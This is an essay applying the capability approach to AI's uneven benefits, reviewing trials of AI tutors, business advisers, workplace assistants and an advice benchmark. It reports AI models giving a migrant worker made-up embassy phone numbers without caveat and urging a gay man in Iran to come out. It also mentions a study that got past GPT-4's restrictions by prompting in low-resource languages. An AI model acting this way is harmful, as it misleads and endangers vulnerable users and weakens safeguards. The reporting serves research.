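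A follower of Sen therefore can't take the weak correlation between hours of AI use and wellbeing as proof that hours don't track capability. The tutor trials are more useful here because they measured students' results rather than their feelings. But grades measure only part of what students become able to do, and none of these trials followed students into the jobs their courses were meant to lead to.

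## Why the same AI tool helps some people and not others

An average grade can also hide large differences between students. If an AI tutor raises half of a class's marks by ten points and lowers the other half's by ten, the average stays the same and the tutor looks harmless. A follower of Sen would expect uneven results, because people differ in the personal, social and environmental "conversion factors" that affect what they can do with the same tool. In several trials, researchers have given people equal access to the same AI system and then checked who gained.

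### Skill and judgement

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 maths classes were assigned to use Google's Gemini tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. Pupils in those classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The true effect plausibly lies between 0.03 and 0.49 standard deviations.

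Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The estimated benefit was about 0.45 for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, 0.25 for an average pupil, and 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The tutor's teaching style may partly explain this, since about 76% of its messages were guiding questions and only 2% gave direct solutions. A pupil who half understands fractions can learn from a guiding question, but one who doesn't know what a denominator is may be unable to answer it.

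Part of the pattern may come from pupils' year group instead. The tutor raised scores by about 0.35 in grade 8 and slightly lowered them in grade 7. If grade 8 pupils also started with higher scores, strong pupils could appear to benefit more partly because they were a year further on. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so a few unusual teachers could have produced the difference between grades. Pupils' reading ability made no measurable difference, perhaps because weak readers could rely on their partners. Google & Fab AI still suspect that reading is an important barrier, but these figures don't support that.

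Results differed more sharply between participants in a trial in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements. They gave a random half access to a business adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the other half a business training guide. Both groups then answered four surveys about their revenue and profits over two months.

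In the published version, Otis and colleagues found no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those above it may have done more than 15% better. The evidence for the gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss, because chance would produce a difference as large as the stronger owners' about 7% of the time even if the adviser had no effect on them.

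Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while stronger owners more often chose ideas that suited their own business. One car-wash owner, for example, introduced a popular detergent and started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

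Suppose Wanjiru and Otieno each run a car wash, and the adviser sends both of them the same four suggestions. Cutting prices would lower their profits by 8%, and advertising would lower them by 4%. Selling cold drinks would raise profits by 5%, and using a better detergent would raise them by 7%. Wanjiru cuts prices and advertises, and loses 12%. Otieno sells cold drinks and uses a better detergent, and gains 12%. The average effect is zero, and a usage log would show that both used the adviser equally.

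Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that the weaker owners lacked the judgement to tell good advice from bad. That is plausible, but successful owners may differ from struggling ones in other ways, such as having more cash. Wanjiru can cut her prices without spending anything, but she needs cash to stock cold drinks. If she followed the worse advice because she couldn't afford to follow the better advice, a small loan might help her more than training in how to judge advice. Researchers could test this by giving some struggling owners a grant along with the AI adviser.

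### Law, gender and employers' power

Neither trial found a significant difference between what male and female participants gained. But the female participants in both trials had already got past many of the barriers that women face. The girls in Sierra Leone used the tutor during lessons, on the same devices as the boys, and the women in the Kenyan trial already ran businesses and could use WhatsApp. A woman whose husband keeps the family's only phone would probably never have joined.

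Equal gains can also leave an existing gap in place. In the Sierra Leonean classes without the tutor, girls finished about 0.3 standard deviations behind boys who had started with the same maths score, and the tutor did not significantly narrow that gap. The trial can't show what caused it, but if girls had more housework or teachers expected less of them, a better tutor would not remove the cause.

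Sometimes the law prevents people from using what they learn. Afghanistan bars girls over twelve from secondary school. A girl there might learn algebra from an AI tutor at home and still have no way to earn a school certificate.

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models take such obstacles into account when they give advice. It used 400 messages asking for help, set in more than 80 regions and based on conditions documented by United Nations agencies and Human Rights Watch. The fictional writer of each message formally has a right or service but can't use it, and never states the obstacle outright. In one message, a girl watches her twin brother leave for school each morning.

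To check that the messages were realistic, Iranmanesh and colleagues showed a random 200 of them to 57 people from 37 countries. Each reader lived in the region concerned or had recently spent years there. Before seeing any background, they described who they thought was writing, and they recognised the situation in 94.5% of cases. An Afghan reader, for example, recognised the girl with the twin brother. But each person read at most four messages, so most messages can have had only one reader. The researchers also recruited mainly through universities, and a student from Pakistan may recognise a child trapped in debt bondage without knowing how such a child would write.

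In one message, a Filipina working in Riyadh writes that the work differs from her contract, her employer has her passport, and the agency in Manila told her to sort things out with him. She doesn't mention *kafala*, the Saudi sponsorship system that ties her visa to her employer. Other women have warned her that anyone who runs away can face arrest. Her family needs her wages, but she urgently needs to leave, and she asks whom she can call on a Sunday.

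Two of the models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly identified the Philippine embassy as a place that could help her. But each gave a phone number that doesn't match any the embassy publishes, and neither response included a warning that the number might be wrong. She may have only one chance to call without her employer finding out, and an access metric would count her as served even if she used that chance on a wrong number.

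Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored every reply from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected the person's situation, whether the person could do what it recommended, whether its tone fitted, how honest it was about uncertainty, and how safe it was to follow. For most of these scores, Gemini first had to list what the person's message implied and quote the words that implied it. A reply to the woman in Riyadh could therefore lose marks for ignoring that her employer had her passport, but not for missing something she hadn't hinted at.

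All 15 models scored higher for understanding people's situations than for giving them advice they could follow. The score fell by 24% on average, from about 3.6 to 2.8. In one case, a PhD student in the United States can't go home for her father's burial because a travel ban may keep her from returning. A model recognised how serious this was, then suggested steps that the ban probably rules out. The models did worst when someone held power over the writer, such as a trafficker or a corrupt official:

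| What limits the person | Messages | Understanding | Advice the person could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and public policy | 236 | 3.76 | 2.99 |
| Social norms and hierarchies | 58 | 3.50 | 2.56 |
| Other people's power | 47 | 3.17 | 2.25 |
| Missing infrastructure | 24 | 3.32 | 2.61 |
| The state of the economy | 15 | 3.44 | 2.57 |
| Health or disability | 9 | 3.63 | 2.74 |
| Distance, climate or terrain | 6 | 3.54 | 2.83 |
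| Skill and literacy | 3 | 3.53 | 2.93 |

The gap may look larger than it is, because the judge used a different marking scheme for each score. If the judge was stricter about advice, every model would score lower on it. But strictness is less likely to explain why the drop was only 5% for the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and 28% to 37% for the four weakest. Models therefore seem able to get better at giving advice that fits people's circumstances.

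Safety improved less, and no model averaged more than 3.1 out of 5 on it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.8 for tone but 3.1 for safety. When a man in Iran who is secretly gay wrote that he feared being hanged, three models encouraged him to come out to his wife. The safety scores are partly unfair, since the judge used the full background, including facts the message didn't reveal. But advice can endanger a person even if the message left out the facts that made it dangerous.

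*HearsayBench* measures advice and doesn't follow real users, who could ignore bad advice. The AI judge is one of the 15 models tested, although it agreed closely with human markers from the regions on a sample, and a second AI judge gave similar scores. The models also had to answer after a single message, whereas in practice a chatbot could first ask the woman in Riyadh whether her employer checks her phone.

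### Connection, distance and language

The Sierra Leone trial supplied much of what a school needs to use an AI tutor. Each of the 12 schools had a monitor who charged the devices before lessons and helped when something broke. Teachers had a day's training, and 69% of pupils in the tutor classes reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. Google & Fab AI had expected far less, because voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5%. A ministry that gave every pupil the app but not the monitors or the training probably wouldn't get the same results.

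Otis and colleagues chose WhatsApp because nearly 90% of Kenyans use it and messages cost little. But they recruited participants through Facebook, so everyone in the trial was already online. Neither trial can show what the same tool would do for people without a reliable connection.

Distance can also stop people from acting on good information. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells two people that their stomach pain is probably appendicitis. One lives twenty minutes from a hospital and can easily have the operation. The other would have to walk for six hours, but he may still benefit if the chatbot asks how far away the hospital is and tells him to leave at once.

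Language can increase or reduce what a person gains from AI. According to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), AI tends to raise productivity more for people working in a language that isn't their first. Someone who writes good Portuguese but poor English has more to gain from help with an English job application than a native English speaker. But the gain depends on how well the model handles the language the person knows best. Farid gains little because the free chatbots don't understand his dialect. *HearsayBench* can't be used to measure the size of this problem because all its messages are in English.

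### The user a developer has in mind

Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, argue that developers often assume, without noticing, that all their users have the same conversion factors. Their main example is an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. A study led by Ziad Obermeyer found that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. The algorithm used spending on healthcare as a sign of illness, which works only for people who can get care when they need it.

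Two equally ill patients may spend different amounts on treatment. One might have good insurance and spend $9,000 a year, while the other is paid by the hour, lives far from a clinic and spends $3,000. If a hospital gives extra help to everyone whose predicted spending is above $5,000, only the first patient will get it. This would happen even if the algorithm predicted both sums perfectly, because the hospital mistakenly treats spending as a measure of need.

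Ratti and Graves want auditors to ask which conversion factors people must have to benefit from a system, and how its design takes those factors into account. For medical AI, they propose an audit inside the company in four steps:

1. The developers write a detailed record of how they built the system, including its purpose and data.
2. Software searches the record for places where the design depends on facts or assumptions about users' circumstances.
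3. Ethicists or social scientists compare those places with what patients would need in order to benefit.
4. The auditors and developers meet to discuss how to change the design.

In one hypothetical case, a company delivers healthy meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose patients from their medical records. An auditor might notice that the company assumes everyone has a freezer and a microwave, which isn't true of people without stable housing. The developers may also have left out scanned records because they are full of gaps, even though those records may come disproportionately from poorer districts. A patient with no recent test results may have neglected her health, or she may have had no way to get to the clinic.

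This proposal is untested, and its weakness is that auditors have to predict from documents how people will fare. In Kenya, they could have asked whether owners had phones and enough money to act on the advice, but they would have found it much harder to foresee that struggling owners would choose the suggestions that hurt them. Otis and colleagues recommend also tracking what different groups do after using a system and how those decisions turn out. Auditing before launch and monitoring afterward in this way would catch more than either alone.

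General-purpose chatbots have too many uses for such an audit to cover. But unlike a hospital's spending algorithm, they can ask people about their circumstances, such as why they missed an appointment.

### When the least skilled gain most

Much of the research on AI at work finds that less skilled workers benefit more, the opposite of what happened in Kenya. *Who the Agent Rewards*, a guide to such studies, describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,179 customer support agents. With an AI assistant, the agents resolved 14% more problems an hour. Novices improved by about 30%, while the most skilled improved little. In another study, of 758 consultants, AI raised the performance of below-average consultants by 43% and that of above-average ones by 17%.

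Other results are less consistent. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), an experiment with Alibaba's customer service staff, access to AI shortened the time agents took to identify a customer's problem. This time fell most for the middle fifth of agents (10.9%), compared with 6.4% for the weakest fifth and 3.9% for the strongest. But the total length of chats fell most for the weakest agents.

The simplest explanation is that the tasks differ. A support agent can often send a suggested reply as it stands, so even someone who couldn't have written it benefits. Running a business is more open-ended, and the owner has to decide which suggestions fit. If all four of the adviser's suggestions to Wanjiru and Otieno had been worth between 3% and 5%, both would have gained whichever they chose. The consultants provide some evidence for this. On a task the AI couldn't do well, those who used it were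 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who didn't.

People also need to know when to rely on AI. In *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues asked 732 people to judge whether the people in 160 photographs were over 21. Some had help from an AI system that was more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the best. It helped those with low ability most, especially if they knew their ability was low.

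Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, Ruth 60% and Paul 85%. If both always follow the AI, Ruth gains 15 percentage points and Paul loses 10. But if Ruth believes she is right 90% of the time, she may ignore the AI and gain nothing. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI would reduce inequality in performance nearly twice as much if everyone judged their own ability correctly. Judging one's own ability correctly is therefore a conversion factor too, and a short test with feedback might improve it.

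Workplace studies may also make AI look more equalising than it would be elsewhere, because the employer has already supplied many of the other things people need to benefit from it. Every support agent has a job, a computer, a working connection and a supervisor who notices mistakes. The business owners in Kenya had to find their own customers and bear their own losses.

The studies also measure different things. Researchers usually measure support agents' performance while they have the assistant, but the pupils in Sierra Leone took a maths test to show what they had learnt. Like Tomas, a weak worker can hand in good work with a tool's help and learn little, so weak workers may catch up with strong ones in output but not in skill.

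In programming, it is easy to confuse who gains most from AI with who succeeds most often with it. According to *The verification divide*, three trials with 4,867 software developers found that AI coding tools increased the number of tasks they completed by about 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced. Yet in Anthropic's June 2026 data on coding agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with more experience. These results needn't conflict, because Anthropic's figures show how often people succeeded with AI, not how much AI improved their chances. If the novices could have completed almost none of those tasks alone, and the experienced programmers most of them, the novices may have gained more.

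Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle which of these differences matters most. Researchers would give the same people one AI tool for a narrow task, such as writing an advertisement, and another for an open-ended task, such as deciding how to save a failing shop. If Wanjiru gained more than Otieno from the first tool but less from the second, the difference would be due to the task. If she gained less than he did from both, her circumstances would more likely be the cause.

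## Whether one list of capabilities can serve different cultures

Profit is a fair measure for Wanjiru and Otieno because both run car washes and want them to make money. It is harder to compare what AI has done for people in Nairobi, Seoul and Copenhagen, who may want different things from their lives. Someone making that comparison has to decide which capabilities count, and a statistician can't decide that for her. If she asks people how well they are doing, she also has to check that the same answer means the same thing in each city, which a statistician can help her do.

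### Who should draw up the list

Sen (2004) explained in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* why he doesn't offer a fixed list. Measuring poverty requires a different selection of capabilities from assessing human rights, and he thought people should choose and weigh capabilities for each purpose through public discussion. A "fixed and final" list also could not reflect what people learn later. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Sen has never explained in detail how people should make these choices.

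Nussbaum thinks this leaves too much open. If each nation justified its own list, a nation that saw no point in educating girls could leave schooling off. Deferring to traditional ideas of justice is especially risky for women, because those ideas have often made them second-class citizens. At a public discussion in 2001, Sen said that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly, just as men can use their strength to beat women. Nussbaum replied that some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race.

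She intends her own list for every country but keeps its headings abstract so that each country can fill in the details. Germany's limits on free speech, for example, may suit Germany but be too strict for the United States. She also separates justifying the list from enforcing it. She would let outsiders try to persuade a government to adopt it, but would allow military or economic sanctions only in very grave circumstances, such as crimes against humanity.

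Critics still find the capability approach too Western. The philosopher Krushil Watene argues that in its present form it can't capture the physical and spiritual relationship that many Māori have with nature. Argenton and Rossi question whether Sen, by asking everyone to scrutinise and debate their values, already assumes a liberal idea of what a reasonable person is like. Jansson (2015) adds in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’* that Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about it. Replacing the list with deliberation therefore doesn't remove every contestable assumption.

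Nussbaum replies that people in every culture ask what they are able to do and what opportunities they have. She does not ask anyone to value independence in their own life. A woman who believes in the seclusion of women could accept the list as a set of options for all women and use few of them herself. In *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism*, Nussbaum compares this kind of agreement to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which its framers hoped people of very different beliefs could affirm.

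Nussbaum's reply works well against anyone who claims to speak for a whole culture. A father who says that his people don't educate girls is giving one side of an argument, and his daughter may be on the other. The reply works less well against Watene, who objects that the list leaves something out, not that it imposes too much. The list includes living in contact with nature, but that describes little of what a river means to people who regard it as an ancestor. Nussbaum allows revisions, so she could respond by changing the list.

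Even a perfect list of the kind Nussbaum proposes wouldn't show whether people in Seoul or Copenhagen have gained more from chatbots. Her thresholds set only a minimum, and in *Creating Capabilities* she declines to give a full assessment of the quality of life in a society, "even for comparative purposes".

### What 81,000 people wanted

Another way to find out what matters to people is to ask them. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to discuss their hopes and fears about AI with an AI interviewer. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), 80,508 people took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. Claude then sorted each person's main hope into one of nine categories.

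The most common hope, at 19%, was to do better and more meaningful work. But when the interviewer asked why people wanted to be more productive, many turned out to want something else. Some who began by talking about automating their email really wanted more time with their families. An office worker in Colombia said AI had let them spend an evening cooking with their mother.

Hopes also differed by region. Learning was the main hope of 14% of participants in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. In East Asia, 15% wanted financial independence, compared with 10% worldwide, and participants there often connected it with duties to their parents. Participants in North America and Oceania were especially likely to want help managing daily life.

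The interviews fit both Nussbaum's view and Sen's. Nussbaum could say that a Korean who wants money for their parents' retirement and a Colombian who wants to cook with their mother both value what she calls affiliation. Sen could say that people in different places give the same capability different weight, and that a theorist is unlikely to guess those weights correctly.

They are much weaker evidence about what belongs on a list. The interviewer asked what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, not what a society owes its members. All the participants were Claude users, so people like Farid, whose dialect the free chatbots don't understand, were probably missing. The interviews also weren't public reasoning in Sen's sense, because each person talked alone with a chatbot and didn't hear anyone else's reasons.

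Open interviews are more useful than surveys with fixed lists for finding capabilities that a designer might overlook. One Ukrainian participant, who is mute, had built a text-to-speech bot with Claude and could now talk with friends at almost normal speed. A survey that listed benefits such as "saves time" might have missed this.

### When people expect too little

People who have had few opportunities may ask for less than they would otherwise want. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen discussed a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen doubted that the widows were so much healthier. He thought they had learnt to expect less and complain less.

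Such adaptive preferences create a dilemma for anyone who relies on what people say they want. Suppose a surveyor asks Farid whether he would like a chatbot that understands his dialect, and he says no because his brother reads his letters to him. If she accepts his answer, the company may decide that nobody needs the dialect, and his poor schooling becomes a reason to go on neglecting him. If she records that he needs the chatbot anyway, she claims to know his life better than he does. He may enjoy having his brother read to him, or have good reason not to trust a company with his letters.

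Sen's phrase "reason to value" doesn't settle what the surveyor should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko, describes three readings. If people have reason to value only what they themselves have concluded is valuable, Farid's answer stands. If they have reason to value whatever is objectively good for them, the surveyor can overrule him. If they have reason to value what they would value after proper reflection or public discussion, someone has to find out what Farid would conclude.

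Khader offers a way to proceed in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She denies that people who accept deprivation have generally lost the ability to think for themselves. A woman who eats less than her husband may know that it harms her but judge, correctly, that she would lose his support if she asked for more. Her decision may be the best one available to her. For Khader, a preference is suspect when it meets three conditions:

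1. It conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, for example by damaging her health.
2. She formed it under conditions that were bad for her flourishing.
3. She would probably change it under better conditions, after a chance to think it over.

Even then, Khader sees the suspicion as a reason to talk to the person and improve her options, and doesn't think it gives outsiders a general right to overrule her.

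The company could follow this advice by offering Farid a free voice service in his dialect for three months, while his brother keeps reading to him. If Farid starts using it for his letters, his earlier answer probably reflected what he thought was possible. If he tries it and goes back to his brother, the company has a much better reason to respect his refusal. His usage would be good evidence because the company improved his options before measuring it. Nussbaum (2014) also argues that having capabilities in a society encourages people to hope for more, so a survey taken before the service exists may underestimate demand.

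Khader's approach doesn't entirely avoid the dispute over lists, because someone has to say what basic flourishing includes. She wants people from different cultures to work out a deliberately minimal account, which makes disagreement less likely but still possible. It is also much easier to try an app for three months than to try leaving a marriage or a religion.

### Letting the community choose

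In *Envisioning Communities* (2021), Bondi, Xu and colleagues apply Sen's idea of public reasoning to AI projects. They want the people a project affects to choose which capabilities it should expand and to judge afterwards whether it succeeded. Researchers would find partners through local organisations, compensate them for their time and give them the power to end the project. Some of the team had helped run workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai with health officials, charities and companies. Participants identified needs that AI researchers would have missed on their own.

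Members of a community also disagree with one another. Suppose a new factory would bring jobs to 900 residents but pollute the river that another 100 live beside. The factory would probably win a vote by 900 to 100. Bondi and colleagues therefore prefer a moderated discussion aimed at a decision everyone can reasonably accept. They also say that a project mustn't raise overall welfare by depriving individuals of basic entitlements.

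That rule is sensible, but it doesn't come from the community. It protects the people by the river only if someone has already decided that health is a basic entitlement, which is the kind of decision Nussbaum's list records. So although Bondi and colleagues prefer community consensus to her list, they seem to need at least a short list of their own.

Local choice also makes projects harder to compare. If one village asks for help with reading letters and another for help with selling crops, a funder can find out whether each project achieved its aim but can't easily tell which did more good. Bondi and colleagues accept that their method takes much more time and money than AI researchers usually spend, and they don't endorse any particular way of measuring the results.

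Nigatu and Talat (2024), in *A Capabilities Approach to Studying Bias and Harm in Language Technologies*, make a similar proposal for languages that AI researchers have neglected. They worry that developers will take tools built for English into other communities without asking what people there need. Safeguards can also fail, and they cite an experiment in which researchers got past GPT-4's restrictions by writing to it in languages with little available data. Nigatu and Talat would ask a community which technologies its members are able to use, what stops them using others, what they need, and which harms nobody is measuring. The proposal consists of questions rather than results, so how well it works is still unknown.

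The question about unmeasured harms is especially important because someone who only counted supported languages would record a new model as a gain even if it also caused harm. Chair (2026) warns in *Reframing Impact* that collecting language data may help states and companies monitor what people say, and that favouring some languages may worsen political tensions. A model that understands Farid's dialect could explain his landlord's letter to him, but the police could also use it to search recordings of his neighbours' phone calls.

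### When the same score means different things

Suppose people in two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, agree that being able to deal with official letters matters. Surveyors in both ask, "How easily can you deal with official letters?" and offer answers from 1 (with great difficulty) to 5 (very easily). The average answer is 3 in Arden and 4 in Belmar.

Belmar seems better off, but people may have different reference points. Someone in Arden may compare herself with a cousin who is a lawyer, while someone in Belmar compares herself with grandparents who couldn't read. People also have different response styles. Some avoid the ends of a scale, and others tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests.

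A simple model of this is *answer = a + b × ability*. Here *a* is the answer someone with no ability would give, and *b* is how much the answer rises with each extra unit of ability. Suppose *b* is 0.5 in both countries, but *a* is 1 in Arden and 3 in Belmar, where people rate themselves more generously. If average ability is 4 out of 10 in Arden and 2 in Belmar, the averages are:

- Arden: 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3
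- Belmar: 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4

The country with less ability has the higher score.

Researchers can't observe ability directly, so they ask several related questions, perhaps about letters, forms and phone calls to government offices. They then test for *measurement invariance*, meaning that the questions relate to the ability in the same way in both countries. They check whether the same questions group together, whether each question has the same *b*, and whether it has the same *a*. Averages are comparable only if the questions pass all three checks, at least approximately.

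The test works well when the problem affects only one question. If people in Belmar rate themselves unusually highly on letters but not on forms or phone calls, the letters question will stand out. But if they rate themselves two points too high on every question, the test won't detect the mistake, because their results will look just like those of a more able population.

*Anchoring vignettes* can help with this. These are short descriptions of fictional people whom everyone in the survey rates on the same scale as themselves. Suppose Sara needs a neighbour to read every letter to her, while Idris can read his letters but needs help with the forms. The typical ratings are:

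| Person rated | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Sara | 1 | 3 |
| Idris | 2 | 4 |
| Themselves | 3 | 4 |

Sara and Idris have the same abilities in both countries, so the higher ratings in Belmar come from people using the scale more generously. Typical people in Arden rate themselves above Idris, while those in Belmar rate themselves level with him, so Arden is ahead.

This sort of reversal also happens in real surveys. Gary King and colleagues proposed the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), where they compared how much say people in China and Mexico thought they had in government. People in China rated their say higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. After King and colleagues used vignettes to correct the answers, Mexico ranked higher.

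Vignettes might also reveal some adaptive preferences. If the Bengali widows had called a fictional woman with a constant cough healthy, researchers would have had reason to distrust the widows' high ratings of their own health. But the method assumes that people judge themselves and the fictional person by the same standard. A widow who thought that other women deserved treatment for a cough, but that she should put up with hers, would violate that assumption. The method also assumes that everyone understands the vignette in the same way. Readers in Belmar might assume that Sara is elderly and so rate her more kindly.

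Watching people deal with a real letter avoids self-ratings, but the results still aren't automatically comparable. A letter about a tax that exists only in Arden would be harder for people in Belmar, however well they read.

A funder choosing where to expand an AI system may only need to know where it helped more, not which country is better off. In that case, she can compare gains. If the system raises ability by two units in each country, the average answer rises by one point in both, because *a* cancels out. This comparison works only if *b* is the same in both countries and *a* doesn't change in the meantime. *a* could change if the system makes people more demanding of themselves, as a good course might do to Leila.

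Anthropic's interviews raise a similar problem, because Claude scored each one from 1 to 7 for how positive the person was about AI. 67% of participants scored 5 or more. Anthropic rated 24% of those in Sub-Saharan Africa as negative about AI, compared with 36% in Western Europe. Anthropic suggests that people in poorer countries may see new technology as a way to get ahead, may have felt less threat to their jobs, or may be unusually keen early adopters. Differences in politeness, or in how Claude interprets different languages, might also explain part of the gap. Researchers could check by translating the same fictional interviews into many languages and seeing whether Claude gives them the same scores.

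### Whether an hour is the same everywhere

A defender of usage metrics could take these difficulties as a reason to count hours of use instead. An hour means the same thing in Arden and Belmar, and counting hours doesn't require vignettes or a debate about Māori philosophy. This is an advantage for planning server capacity or finding places where hardly anyone uses AI.

But an evaluator who uses hours to compare benefits must assume an hour is worth about the same everywhere. Suppose someone in Arden needs two messages to get a chatbot to explain a letter, while someone in Belmar needs six because the chatbot handles her language badly. A company that counted messages would think the person in Belmar was benefiting more, though both got the same result. The quality of the advice may vary too, since *HearsayBench* found that models gave less usable advice to people under someone else's power.

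The chatbot may behave differently in each language. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes a study in which Anthropic analysed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. The study found systematic differences between languages, though its four measures captured only a small part of the variation between conversations. Nobody knows whether warmth or rigour helps users more, so the results don't show which language gets the better service, but they give a reason to doubt that an hour with Claude provides the same service in Hindi and Russian.

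Adding up hours of use also involves a judgement about what matters, because an hour spent learning to read counts the same as an hour spent asking for celebrity gossip. Nussbaum would publicly defend valuing them differently and invite objections, whereas a company that reports total hours gives them equal weight without having to defend that choice.

Rawls did defend his list of primary goods, and researchers can compare many of them without asking people to rate themselves. But he chose the list for citizens of a democratic society, and its items may not matter equally everywhere. Money is a weaker guide to someone's position if she gets land, childcare and support in old age from relatives rather than buying them. Researchers who count resources therefore avoid most of the problems with survey answers, but they still have to decide what should count. Those who count hours face the same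 question when they compare whether an hour in Belmar did as much good as an hour in Arden. To answer that, they have to find out what people in each country were able to do with the hour.

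## Whether an ability that depends on an AI tool counts

What people can do after an hour with an AI also depends on whether they still have access to it. Tomas could hand in correct answers about wiring with the AI tutor open, but he couldn't trace a fault in the exam room without it. An evaluator will find a new ability only if he can use the tutor during the test.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes *Y*, the quality of the work a person produces with AI, from *K₀* and *K₁*, what the person can do unaided before and after a period of using it. The difference, *K₁ − K₀*, is what the person has learnt. Suppose Leila and Tomas could each solve 2 wiring problems out of 10 unaided at the start of term. By the end, both solve 9 with the AI tutor, but without it Leila solves 8 and Tomas still solves 2. Their *Y* is the same, but *K₁ − K₀* is 6 for Leila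 and 0 for Tomas. Fan points out that AI companies can learn something about *Y* from their usage data, but nothing about *K₁*.

### Practising with AI, then working without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured how well nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey did maths with and without AI. During practice, one group had a GPT-4 chatbot resembling ChatGPT, another had a version that gave hints rather than answers, and a third had no AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in an exam where nobody could use AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice than those without AI, and about the same in the exam.

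Most pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer. Only 51% of the chatbot's answers were correct, according to PsyPost, so the pupils may have done badly in the exam partly because they had practised mistakes. Current models make far fewer errors in school maths.

But AI can also lower later scores when its answers are right. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants an assistant that had the correct solutions to a series of fraction problems. After 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning. On the next three, participants who had used it solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone, and they skipped more problems. The true effect is probably smaller, because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak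 participants could pass that test with the assistant's help. In a second experiment, everyone took a screening test without AI first, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The two groups of AI users had done similarly well at the start, but they chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints or explanations may have been more interested in learning. Wrong answers also carried no penalty, so some of the drop could be because people tried less hard, not because they had lost skill.

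Other trials found no harm. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it write text lost their gains when they lost access. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that less educated participants kept a modest part of their gains immediately after losing access. Fan suspects that the result depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. That fits most of these trials, but they don't test it directly, because researchers have so far assigned people different tools and cannot assign how people think.

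### Skills at work

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested 487 consultants from Boston Consulting Group on data science tasks outside their expertise. According to Neely's *The skill was in the tool, not the person* (2026), the trial took place in 2024 and has now appeared in Nature Human Behaviour. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the others in coding, 20 in statistics and 18 in prediction. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better than the others at answering technical questions. But each consultant had only two 90-minute tasks, which is little time to learn a new field.

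Using an AI tool for three months might improve what some professionals can do without it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* summarises a trial of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms, run by the MIT economist David Autor and six Google employees. Two-thirds of the lawyers received an AI drafting assistant, and after 90 days their drafts scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than those of the lawyers without it. All the lawyers then reviewed and corrected a patent without AI. Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them got either very good or very bad scores.

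Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). The evidence about juniors is thin, because only 24 took the unaided test and only seven of those were in the comparison group. Google also paid for the trial and built the assistant. Still, lawyers need to know how to review a patent to catch an AI system's mistakes, so it matters whether juniors acquire that skill.

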